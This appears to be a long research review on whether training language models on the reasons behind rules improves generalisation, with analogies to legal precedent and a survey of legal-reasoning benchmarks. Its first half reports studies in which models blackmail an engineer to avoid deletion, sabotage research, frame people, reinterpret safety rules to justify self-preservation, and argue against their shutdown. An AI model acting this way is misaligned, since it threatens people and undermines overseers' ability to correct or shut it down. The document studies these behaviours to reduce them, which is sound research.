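People who write specs disagree about how much to explain. Some prefer clear, detailed rules because general values may be too vague to control what a model does in a new situation. Others think a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies. This resembles a difference between two English judges over precedent. Lord Halsbury treated a case as authority only for what it actually decided, while Lord Mansfield thought the law lay in the reasons behind cases.

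Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules and the behavior they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for each spec.

Both additions lowered the misalignment rate compared with the bare rules. They differed more clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The Decoder gives the example of a model that had a rule against irreversible actions and described its own deletion as one.

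| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| rules only | 20% | 6% |
| rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The deletion example shows how a reason can help. If the rule is there to stop an AI agent from doing permanent damage, it doesn't permit the agent to harm somebody to stay switched on, even though a deletion fits the words "irreversible action". A subrule saying that shutting down the agent doesn't count could also close this loophole, but its writer would first have to think of it. Lord Denning similarly narrowed a legal decision by confining it to paint shops.

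This experiment combined reasons with rules, so it doesn't show that a developer could drop the rules. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". Reasons may not help in other setups. Khursheed and colleagues, who used a different model and different specs, found that the stated motive for a set of rules made little difference.

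### Right actions without the right reasons

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its work on the same kind of misconduct in its own models, reports that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. In the best-known scenario, an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, and the model learns from his emails that he is having an affair. In a sample transcript, one model wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, called it an "ethical gray area", and argued that its assigned goal of serving American interests came first.

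Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the full version of *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training had left a gap because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, with no tools for the model to use. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

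The researchers first tried the obvious fix, using Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically. The average misalignment rate across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

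Next, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote responses to such scenarios. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within established rules, object to rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model learned only from the responses. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

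The assistant avoided the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed the ethics more in the second. In a sample from the first set, an assistant that looks after fishing boats goes through its goals at length and then rejects sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two. In a sample from the second, an assistant under pressure to alter performance data explains that this would be falsifying records, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

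The weak result from the first set is expected given the earlier count of candidate reasons. An assistant might decline to sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, because the plan could fail, or because it has a more urgent task, and ten thousand refusals are compatible with all three reasons.

In this study, "reasoning" means the explanation that the assistant gives the user for its action or advice. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the private working that some models produce before they answer. The explanation resembles a judge's published opinion more than the judge's private thinking. Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he found his legal reasons after his hunch, and the model's explanation likewise need not describe what caused its response. The model produced the explanation partly to satisfy instructions that the researchers later removed.

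The drop from 15% to 3% is strong evidence that correct actions alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that the explanations made the difference. The extra instructions also called for openness and deference to humans, so they may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. For example, it may have reported a problem to a manager instead of quietly getting on with other work, though neither is sabotage. The amount of data doesn't seem to be responsible, since the researchers got similar results when they cut the datasets they rechecked to the same size, 8,000 transcripts each.

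### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios so close to the test may learn to behave well only in scenarios like those. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight.

In one sample, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the threshold in a rule that requires human approval for any defensive action that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have started to exploit the delay it causes. The assistant declines to pick a number, saying that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should share the decision. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated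 system more authority.

The researchers made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude wrote a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

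Training on three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as training on the scenario dataset, which was about 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the scenarios that resembled the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

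Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full process's 1%. Without step 6, the rewriting, it was 19%. The rate had been 22% to begin with, so the dataset had almost no effect without the rewriting.

This result is puzzling because the responses that Claude didn't rewrite also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and in the earlier scenarios, added instructions were enough to bring the rate down to about 3%. The rewriting must have contributed something that a general instruction didn't, perhaps because Claude had a specific passage to refer to and a draft to correct. The experiment shows that the quality of the response matters far more than the polish of the question. But a rewrite can improve both the advice and the explanation for it, so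 the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice. Separating them would require keeping the advice fixed and rewriting only the explanation.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they also tried teaching the constitution more directly. Like Li and colleagues, they trained a model on generated documents that discuss its spec. They also added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, in which a narrator could describe how a character reached a decision as well as what the character did. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail test.

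The models remembered less of the constitution and made up more when the researchers turned the documents into chats in which an assistant answers questions about its values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts about the world mainly from documents, and that chats mainly teach them how an assistant talks. A model trained on chats in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may therefore learn that assistants make things up.

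A model could also memorize its constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against this. But the researchers found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash, also found that early versions could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

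Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how well the lesson carries over to different scenarios. Even for the later models, a perfect score covers only the test's scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new simulated scenarios in which leading models, including Claude, still misbehaved.

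### Supplying a reason and finding one

The cheese experiment is the clearest evidence in either study about examples that fit several reasons, because the two models differed only in the explanation they were given. It shows that an explanation can determine which reason a model extends to new cases when the examples alone can't. This result supports the repaired rule view's advice to train a model on the reason along with the action.

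Li and colleagues made up both explanations, and each model extended the one it was given, so the result doesn't show that a model will learn the true reason. An engineer who wrote documents explaining that a driver brakes because the dashboard light comes on might well produce a car that brakes in response to the light. This is less of a problem for a company writing a spec, because the company decides what the reason should be. It is a serious problem for anyone learning from someone else's past decisions, including a later court, because the person who made them had her own reason, which the explanation could misstate.

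Examples can expose a wrong explanation. A recording in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian while the light is off would contradict the engineer's documents, and the model would have to give more weight to one or the other. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that documents determined which of two motives a model followed when every example fitted both, but that examples fitting only the opposite motive overrode the documents even when they made up 2% of the total.

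## Whether the content of the reason does the work, and whether it lasts

Adding an explanation to the training data also adds words, which might change what a model learns regardless of what they mean. One way to check this is to replace the explanation with text that explains nothing.

In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy did this with a deliberately trivial behavior, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 150 algebra and arithmetic problems with worked solutions that ended in a boxed answer. These examples were equally consistent with a rule to box all answers and a rule to box only math answers. The model mostly learned the narrower rule. When they asked it for other things, such as gift ideas, facts and technical help, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers.

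Other versions of the model trained on the same solutions with one sentence added at the start of each.

| Sentence added to every solution | Non-math answers boxed |
|---|---|
| none | 10.3% |
| a statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

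The statement about boxing raised the rate by 84 percentage points. The irrelevant sentences raised it by 11 to 52 points, so the most effective one had about 60% of that effect without mentioning boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy suspect that this sentence isn't neutral, because calling the question one of a set of problems may encourage a formatted answer. They don't claim to know why the irrelevant sentences help.

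The filler may have become a cue. Every solution in training began with the same sentence and ended with a boxed answer. If the model then begins a gift recommendation with that sentence, it may box the recommendation because a box always followed the sentence in training. The sentence would be a nuisance feature like the dashboard light, but one that happens to spread the behavior the researchers wanted. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing the sentence and checking whether it still boxes its answers.

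### A rule rather than a justification

Another control helps show how the statement about boxing affects the model. The researchers trained a version without scoring its predictions of the boxed answer itself, so training never directly rewarded writing a box. This version still boxed 97.4% of non-math answers.

Training taught the model to write that it boxes its answers, and the model then apparently did what it had written. Starting a response with this statement also makes a box more likely, but the statement doesn't have to come first. When the researchers trained a slightly newer model on solutions with the statement anywhere from the first sentence to the fifth, it boxed 95.6% of non-math answers.

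De la Fuente and Conmy call the sentence a "reason", but admit that it is a weak stand-in for one. It is closer to a rule, because it describes what the assistant always does but doesn't explain why anyone would want boxes. A justification might be that boxes make answers easy to find, and the model would then have to infer that this applies to gift ideas too. In the trust case, the equivalent of the boxing sentence would be the court's ruling without its reasoning. So the experiment is good evidence that a stated rule can determine how far a behavior extends, but it hardly tests whether a justification can.

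### Explanations made of random words

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) compared real explanations with scrambled ones in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on how natural, complete and relevant the replies were. Adding explanations to the ratings during training improved results in all 18 comparisons, one for each of the three qualities on each of six datasets.

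Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words and tested the ratings for naturalness. Words taken from the real explanations still helped, even in random order. The researchers suggest that the extra text acts as noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its training examples.

However, those words still carried meaning. An explanation for a low rating might include "robotic" or "repetitive", which are informative in any order. Real explanations always worked best, and words taken only from explanations of the same rating worked better than words taken from all explanations. Random dictionary words, the only meaningless control, gave little benefit. On three of the seven test sets, the model did about the same with them as with no explanation, or slightly worse.

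This can be reconciled with the boxing experiment, where irrelevant sentences helped a lot. The boxing filler was identical in every example, so the model could learn to associate it with boxes. Dictionary words that change between examples can't become a cue that way.

### The same advice for different reasons

Replacing a sensible reason with another sensible one is a stricter test than replacing it with nonsense. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with 500 everyday questions involving animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote answers that gave weight to animal suffering, then rewrote them to make that reason more explicit. In a third version, it kept the advice but gave only practical reasons, such as that moving the spider avoids a mess. Lady Hale did something similar in *Whiston* when she agreed with the result but gave a different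 ground for it.

On 200 new prompts, the models trained on welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on practical ones. They didn't bring up animals in answers about code. But the score measured how much concern each answer expressed, and these models had been trained to express it. Scoring only the advice would better show whether the welfare reasons changed what the models recommend.

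The researchers also trained models to argue against being shut down, and tested them in 36 simulated conversations of up to eight turns. The model trained on the most explicit first-person reasons resisted most. In one conversation, as a university help-desk assistant, it kept recommending that the university leave it running during an account migration, although the user had asked only for a short incident note. The comparison model was trained on answers that left out the first-person stake but still argued that a shutdown would lose useful context and disrupt work. The experiment therefore compares stronger reasons with weaker ones, and can't show what happens without any.

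Baines and colleagues raised a different doubt about the cheese experiment, in which documents about affordability or American values determined what models learned from the same chats. Documents that favor American things could make a model more pro-American whether or not it later trains on cheese. To separate the two effects, they measured how strongly each model showed the value, $T$, after four kinds of training, and calculated

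$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is positive if the documents and the examples together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. It should be positive if the documents change how the model interprets the examples.

Baines and colleagues tested both values on six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect only for American values, and Mistral's Nemo showed it only for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and did only one training run per setting, so a few of these results may be flukes. Still, the combined effect seems less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

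### What later training erases

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it a behavior, sometimes to repair damage the teaching caused. Training on the Claude-written examples that Li and colleagues used against agentic misalignment lowered Qwen3-32B's score on a test of hard science questions from about 70% to 46%. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions raised the score to 71%, but also returned the rate of harmful actions to 41%, about what it had been before any of this training. When they mixed Qwen's answers with the Claude examples from the start, the model scored 69% on the science questions and took harmful actions only 4% of the time. These results come from separate series of runs, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

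Explanatory documents made the behavior more durable in an experiment that De la Fuente and Conmy ran only once. They took two of the finished models that Li and colleagues had released, one trained on examples alone and one trained on documents first, and gave both the same harmless extra training. At their worst points, the examples-only model had lost 88% of its improvement and the model trained on documents first had lost 39%.

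The advantage disappeared in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that linked helpful AI systems with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. They scored both on 26 questions about animal welfare, then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Later training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
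|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The gap closed because the document model lost about 25 points while the other model gained 11. That gain came from examples that weren't about animals, which suggests that the score partly measures skill at answering questions. The comparison was also uneven, because the document model had trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other on 0.19 million. And Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately avoided moral arguments in their documents, which presented concern for animals as something that competent institutions simply have. The study gives reason to doubt that the effects of document training last, but it provides little evidence about whether the effects of a good explanation would last longer.

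Later training doesn't always erase the effect. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), attempts to get harmful output from a model succeeded 22.8% of the time after standard fine-tuning. Using safety reasoning as ordinary fine-tuning data didn't change that rate. Using the same data at an earlier stage of training reduced it to 7.5%, and standard fine-tuning afterwards reduced it further, to 5.4%. The stage at which a model is trained on safety reasoning can therefore matter as much as the reasoning itself.

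Examples that contradict the explanation weaken the learned behavior more than unrelated ones do. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B after changing 2% of its training examples to oppose its spec. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had trained on the documents. The rate was 65% without the documents, so they still offered considerable protection.

### Two tests on company models

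Most of these experiments used small or openly available models. Google DeepMind researchers adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, using a short list of desired traits. They trained it on documents about a Gemini with those traits, on chats that demonstrated them, or on both. Four tests put the model in situations unlike those in its training, such as playing a therapist to a client with worsening delusions. The chats improved behavior on all four tests. The documents helped on most, often adding to the improvement from the chats, but the researchers only achieved this after many weeks of failed attempts that badly damaged the model's abilities.

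In one of those attempts, the researchers tried to teach good judgment about when to act by writing examples in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example made sense, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers concluded that too many examples of the form "if X then Y" teach a model to always do Y. Their successful documents explained why each action displayed the trait, but the researchers didn't test those documents without the explanations.

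OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through math, coding and similar tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

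On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good AI behavior and the copy trained on bad AI behavior did about equally well, and both did better than the copy trained without the documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average.

This contradicts Li and colleagues less than it may seem to. The documents were fictional scenarios about AI in general, with no spec for the model to follow. They did include the AI's reasons for choosing one action over another, but OpenAI left out safety training, so the model never trained on examples of good behavior that those reasons could explain. Stories about AI had little lasting effect by themselves in this setup, but the experiment didn't test whether an explanation helps a model interpret examples.

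Baines and colleagues came closer to testing that, in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships under a charter with seven rules. The documents covered all seven rules, and the examples demonstrated five of them. In situations that depended on the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The explanation extended the behavior beyond the examples, but not reliably enough for a developer to leave a rule undemonstrated.

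### Reasons that played no part in the act

A reason can influence a learner even if it had nothing to do with why the demonstrator acted. In the study by Shah and colleagues, other models rated each conversation twelve times and explained each rating. The researchers averaged the ratings and had a model merge the explanations into one. No model had used the merged explanation to reach the averaged rating, but training on the explanation still helped.

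*From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) calls an explanation spurious if a model constructs it afterwards to fit the answer and it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. Judges who start with a hunch, as Joseph Hutcheson did, produce explanations of the same kind. Developers often collect a model's own explanations for training and keep those that come with correct answers. The paper points out that this can't separate spurious explanations from faithful ones, because both can accompany the same correct answer.

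Inoculation prompting is a training technique that uses a false explanation of how the examples came about. Suppose a developer has to train a model on examples of insecure code, which can make the model behave badly in general. She adds an instruction asking for insecure code to each example, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction played no part in producing the examples, but the model behaves better than it would have if trained without it.

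*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining the behavior away. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, the pressure that training puts on a response is

$$\log \frac{q}{p},$$

where $q$ is how likely the response is in the training data and $p$ is how likely the model already was to give it. Suppose the data always contains insecure code and the model would write it 1% of the time. The pressure is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If the instruction makes the model write insecure code half the time, the pressure falls to $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Most of what the model would have learned about itself is now something it can put down to the instruction.

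The content of an inoculating instruction is essential. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions describing the bad behavior worked, but an irrelevant instruction and a placebo worded much like a successful instruction did not. Fillers did far better in the boxing experiment, perhaps because they only had to spread a behavior, whereas an inoculating instruction has to explain one.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, showed that the explanation can be entirely invented. They made up a word for a "quarantine" in which AI systems misbehave on purpose so that researchers can study them, and taught a model its meaning through documents. They then trained the model on thousands of examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a note placing the model in quarantine. After this training, it gave risky advice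 21% of the time without the note, compared with 49% for a model that had trained with the note but never learned what the word meant. The method worked less well on a smaller model and a larger one, and it did no better than asking for bad advice during training.

A link between two behaviors may not need a reason. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about made-up characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. Models trained on the Ducky documents showed neither habit at first. But when the researchers then trained them only to explain science like a rubber duck, they also began urging users to give up their friendships. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of test responses, and it never appeared in models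 that hadn't trained on the documents.

This result, from October 2026, is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that the cheese documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value. Describing both habits as belonging to one character may be enough to connect them. Either way, a developer who writes explanatory documents may also link behaviors she didn't mean to connect.

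Truth matters more to someone who wants to predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how much a model's explanations helped an observer predict its answers. Explanations written after the answer helped only modestly, while step-by-step reasoning helped much more. But even reasoning written before the answer can mislead. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that had studied the charter. As it narrowed down the crews, the model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting the rules word for word, but then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

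## Whether language models can find what a past decision turned on

A language model could quote the reason for a past decision and then decide a new case on some other basis. A lawyer applying *Howe* to an attempted murder has to say what the court decided in *Howe*, work out whether the victim's survival matters, and then decide the new case on that basis. A model might manage one step and fail at the next, so it helps to test them separately.

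### Stating what a case decided

American judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses describing what the cited case held. In CaseHOLD, a widely used test, the note is removed and a model must pick it out of five options, four of which come from other citations with similar wording. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models available in October 2026 on all 5,314 test questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 88.2% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 77.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 75.2%. These are inexpensive models, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do.

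Demir then added the option "none of these" and replaced the right holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of the questions. In those questions, Gemini still picked a holding 37.8% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67.1%, and Claude Haiku 81.1%, so a good score on the original test can come partly from choosing the closest of five options. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a holding only 30.1% of the time, but it also answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the questions that did include the right holding.

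CaseHOLD is also an indirect test of finding a ratio, because the model picks the holding that fits in a passage from a later judgment, without access to the cited judgment itself.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) comes closer. In one of its tasks, a model is given a full Korean judgment and labels a summary of it correct or incorrect. In one case, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, labeled as correct a summary that gave this conclusion but left out the grounds for it, which were the evidence of incapacity and the court's answer to the lower court.

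Such omissions were the most common failure among the 13 models tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 0.835 out of 1, but scored only 0.533 on questions about omissions. The hardest task was picking out the relevant precedents from a list. The models could write at most 64 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning.

### Inferring a rule from several cases

In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could infer unstated rules from court judgments. They grouped Chinese judgments that cited the same statutory articles, removed the citations, and gave models five to ten judgments at a time. The models had to state the rules the cases shared, including when each rule applies, what conduct it covers and its legal consequences. A rule had to apply to more than half of the cases in its group. Legal researchers wrote reference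 answers for 216 groups, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the models' rules with those answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the best overall score when the researchers simply asked for the rules. It found 74.7% of the rules that came from statutes but only 43.0% of those implicit in the judges' decisions, while GPT-4o found 55.6% of the statutory rules and 27.8% of the implicit ones. About 71% of the rules Claude proposed were correct.

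The researchers also had models check each proposed rule against the cases and then look for rules they had missed. With this step, DeepSeek-V3 found 64.8% of the implicit rules instead of 47.7%, but the share of its proposed rules that were correct fell from 62.8% to 57.0%. Giving models more cases had a similar effect, probably because the models wrote rules that were too broad. Training on examples helped much more, raising the overall score of Ministral-8B, a small model, from 41.4% to 73.2%, higher than any of the larger models scored without such training.

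One of the researchers' examples of an implicit rule is that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offenses, though no statute requires it. A model that detects this has found a real pattern, and the defendant's sex may have influenced the judges. But a court wouldn't give the defendant's sex as the ground for a sentence, and no later judge has a duty to follow the pattern. A model could therefore do well on this test by describing how courts behave without learning which of their reasons are binding.

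### Telling which differences matter

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models from mid-2025 could distinguish precedents. They invented pairs of trade-secret disputes and described each dispute using four factors from CATO, the teaching program mentioned earlier. A conventional program computed the correct answers from formal definitions.

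Suppose a company won an earlier case in which its rival had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the rival in the new case signed nothing. The missing agreement is a distinction, which the company can downplay if another fact serves the same purpose, such as the rival knowing the information was secret. If no other fact does, the rival can emphasize the distinction. The researchers call a distinction significant if one side can emphasize it and the other can't downplay it.

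| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| list the distinctions | 100% (all models) | 100% (all models) |
| say whether a given distinction can be emphasized or downplayed | 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92.1% (GPT-5) |
| list all the significant distinctions | 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 34.0% (Qwen3-235B, thinking) |

The table covers the five models that reason before answering. Each task had 253 questions. An answer on the last task counted only if the whole list was right, so small errors add up. If a question has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 92.1% of the time, it gets all four right about $0.921^4 = 72\%$ of the time. GPT-5 scored below 34%, so accumulated errors probably don't explain the whole drop. The model seems to have had trouble keeping track of the full analysis.

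Reasoning before answering clearly helped. A version of Qwen3-235B without it scored 30.0% on the second task and got nothing right on the third, while the thinking version scored 78.7% on the second. Within a task, though, models tended to write more before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens on the questions it got wrong and 3,081 on those it got right. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because harder questions probably take longer and also produce more mistakes.

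These scores are a poor guide to late-2026 models, which may do much better at this kind of task. The test also supplied information that a lawyer has to find in the judgment: the factors, the side each one favors and, for the two harder tasks, a diagram of how they relate.

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) examines that earlier step. Zhang and Ashley had models write short passages that each illustrated one of CATO's 26 factors, then recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the passages. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell almost perfectly whether a factor was present. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the activity may just reflect familiar wording. In the smallest model, the single internal feature that best detected "the information could be reverse-engineered"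 also best detected "the defendant reverse-engineered it", two facts that a court would need to keep apart.

### Following the outcome without the ground

Suppose a shop refuses a refund because the customer cheated in an online game. That reason doesn't apply to a customer who never cheated, however similar her request is otherwise. A model that refuses her because the earlier record ends in "DENY" is copying the earlier decision rather than applying the reason for it.

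In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels and facts of past cases each affect a model's decision. They gave a model a written policy, three past cases and a new request, and told it to apply the policy to the request. They paraphrased nine real policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

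For each request, one researcher wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Under the policy, three of these should be approved and three denied. The model saw one set of three at a time, with all three marked APPROVE, all three marked DENY, or no outcomes recorded. The new request stayed the same throughout.

In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update removed its advertised cooperative mode. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, but may grant others at its discretion. The past cases that deserved denial involved in-game currency, a customer banned for cheating, and a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek never approved the new request in six tries when these cases were labeled DENY, but approved it all six times when they were labeled APPROVE.

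The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases deserving approval | Past cases deserving denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| none | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by an average of 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, possibly because the request looked weak next to stronger ones.

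The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested labels, but not unlabeled facts, in a separate experiment that included Claude Haiku 5.5 and used 34 requests under invented policies. The ranges below are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Model and policies | Effect of APPROVE instead of DENY labels | Effect of stronger instead of weaker facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, real policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) |
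| GPT-5.6 Luna, real policies | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, invented policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, invented policies | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, invented policies | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) | – |

A language model can be right to respond to a label. If Steam had refunded someone after 120 hours of play, a customer who played for three would have an even better claim. Horty's *a fortiori* model would support that inference. It fits both the highest figure in DeepSeek's table, 73.6%, and the lowest, 5.6%, where requests stronger than the new one had failed.

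The denial of a weaker request doesn't mean a stronger one should be denied, so correct DENY labels on weaker cases should make little difference. Yet they cut DeepSeek's approval rate from 59.2% to 28.7%. Some of this drop might be reasonable where the policy left room for discretion, since a denial could suggest how strictly the company applies it. But in the Steam example, the currency-purchase and cheating-ban requests failed for reasons unrelated to the new customer.

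The effect of the facts doesn't seem to come from careful reading either. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. Stronger past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 percentage points on requests these people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. If the comparison had revealed real defects in the requests, approvals should have fallen mostly in the second group.

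The labels mattered much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Their effect on DeepSeek fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, while the effect of the facts changed only from −29.0 to −22.3. Overall similarity is a poor guide to whether the reason for a past decision applies to a new request, although courts give more weight to similar precedents. A near-copy can match the new request in almost everything except the fact that decided the past case.

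Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing it, in case the recorded outcome was wrong. By one measure, this removed most of the shift that wrong labels caused, but it missed the researchers' main target because the checking model also made mistakes. None of the past cases gave reasons for their outcomes, so the models had to infer the reason for each one from the policy. A record that said "denied because of the cheating ban" might have made the irrelevant denials easier to ignore.

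### Explanations that lawyers can assess

A model's explanation could show whether it found the right ground for a decision, if the explanation reliably reflects how the model decides. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it predict whether the Court found a violation. Three senior law students then rated the model's reasoning against the Court's.

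GPT-5.4 usually followed the Court's four-step test even without being told to. Giving it an expert's description of the steps raised the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but didn't improve its predictions. It was right in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases, depending on the instructions, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 17. Thoroughness and correct predictions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

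One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The Court accepted that prisons could treat these differently from published books, because outsiders could hide messages in them and staff couldn't reasonably check large quantities. GPT-5.4's analysis missed that practical difference. The model included most of the facts the Court relied on but was worse at leaving out immaterial ones, citing about 21 paragraphs of facts per case where the Court cited about 13.

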